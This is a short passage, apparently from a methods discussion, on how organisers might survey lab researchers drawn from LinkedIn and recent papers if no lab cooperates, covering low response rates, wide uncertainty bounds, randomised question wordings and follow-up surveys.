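If no lab cooperates, the organisers could draw names from LinkedIn and from recent papers. They would miss people with no public profile, and they would have to check employment themselves. The response rate might well be 10%, in which case the true figure could again be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The organisers could still compare wordings by assigning them at random, or ask the same people again a year later to see whether they had changed their minds.
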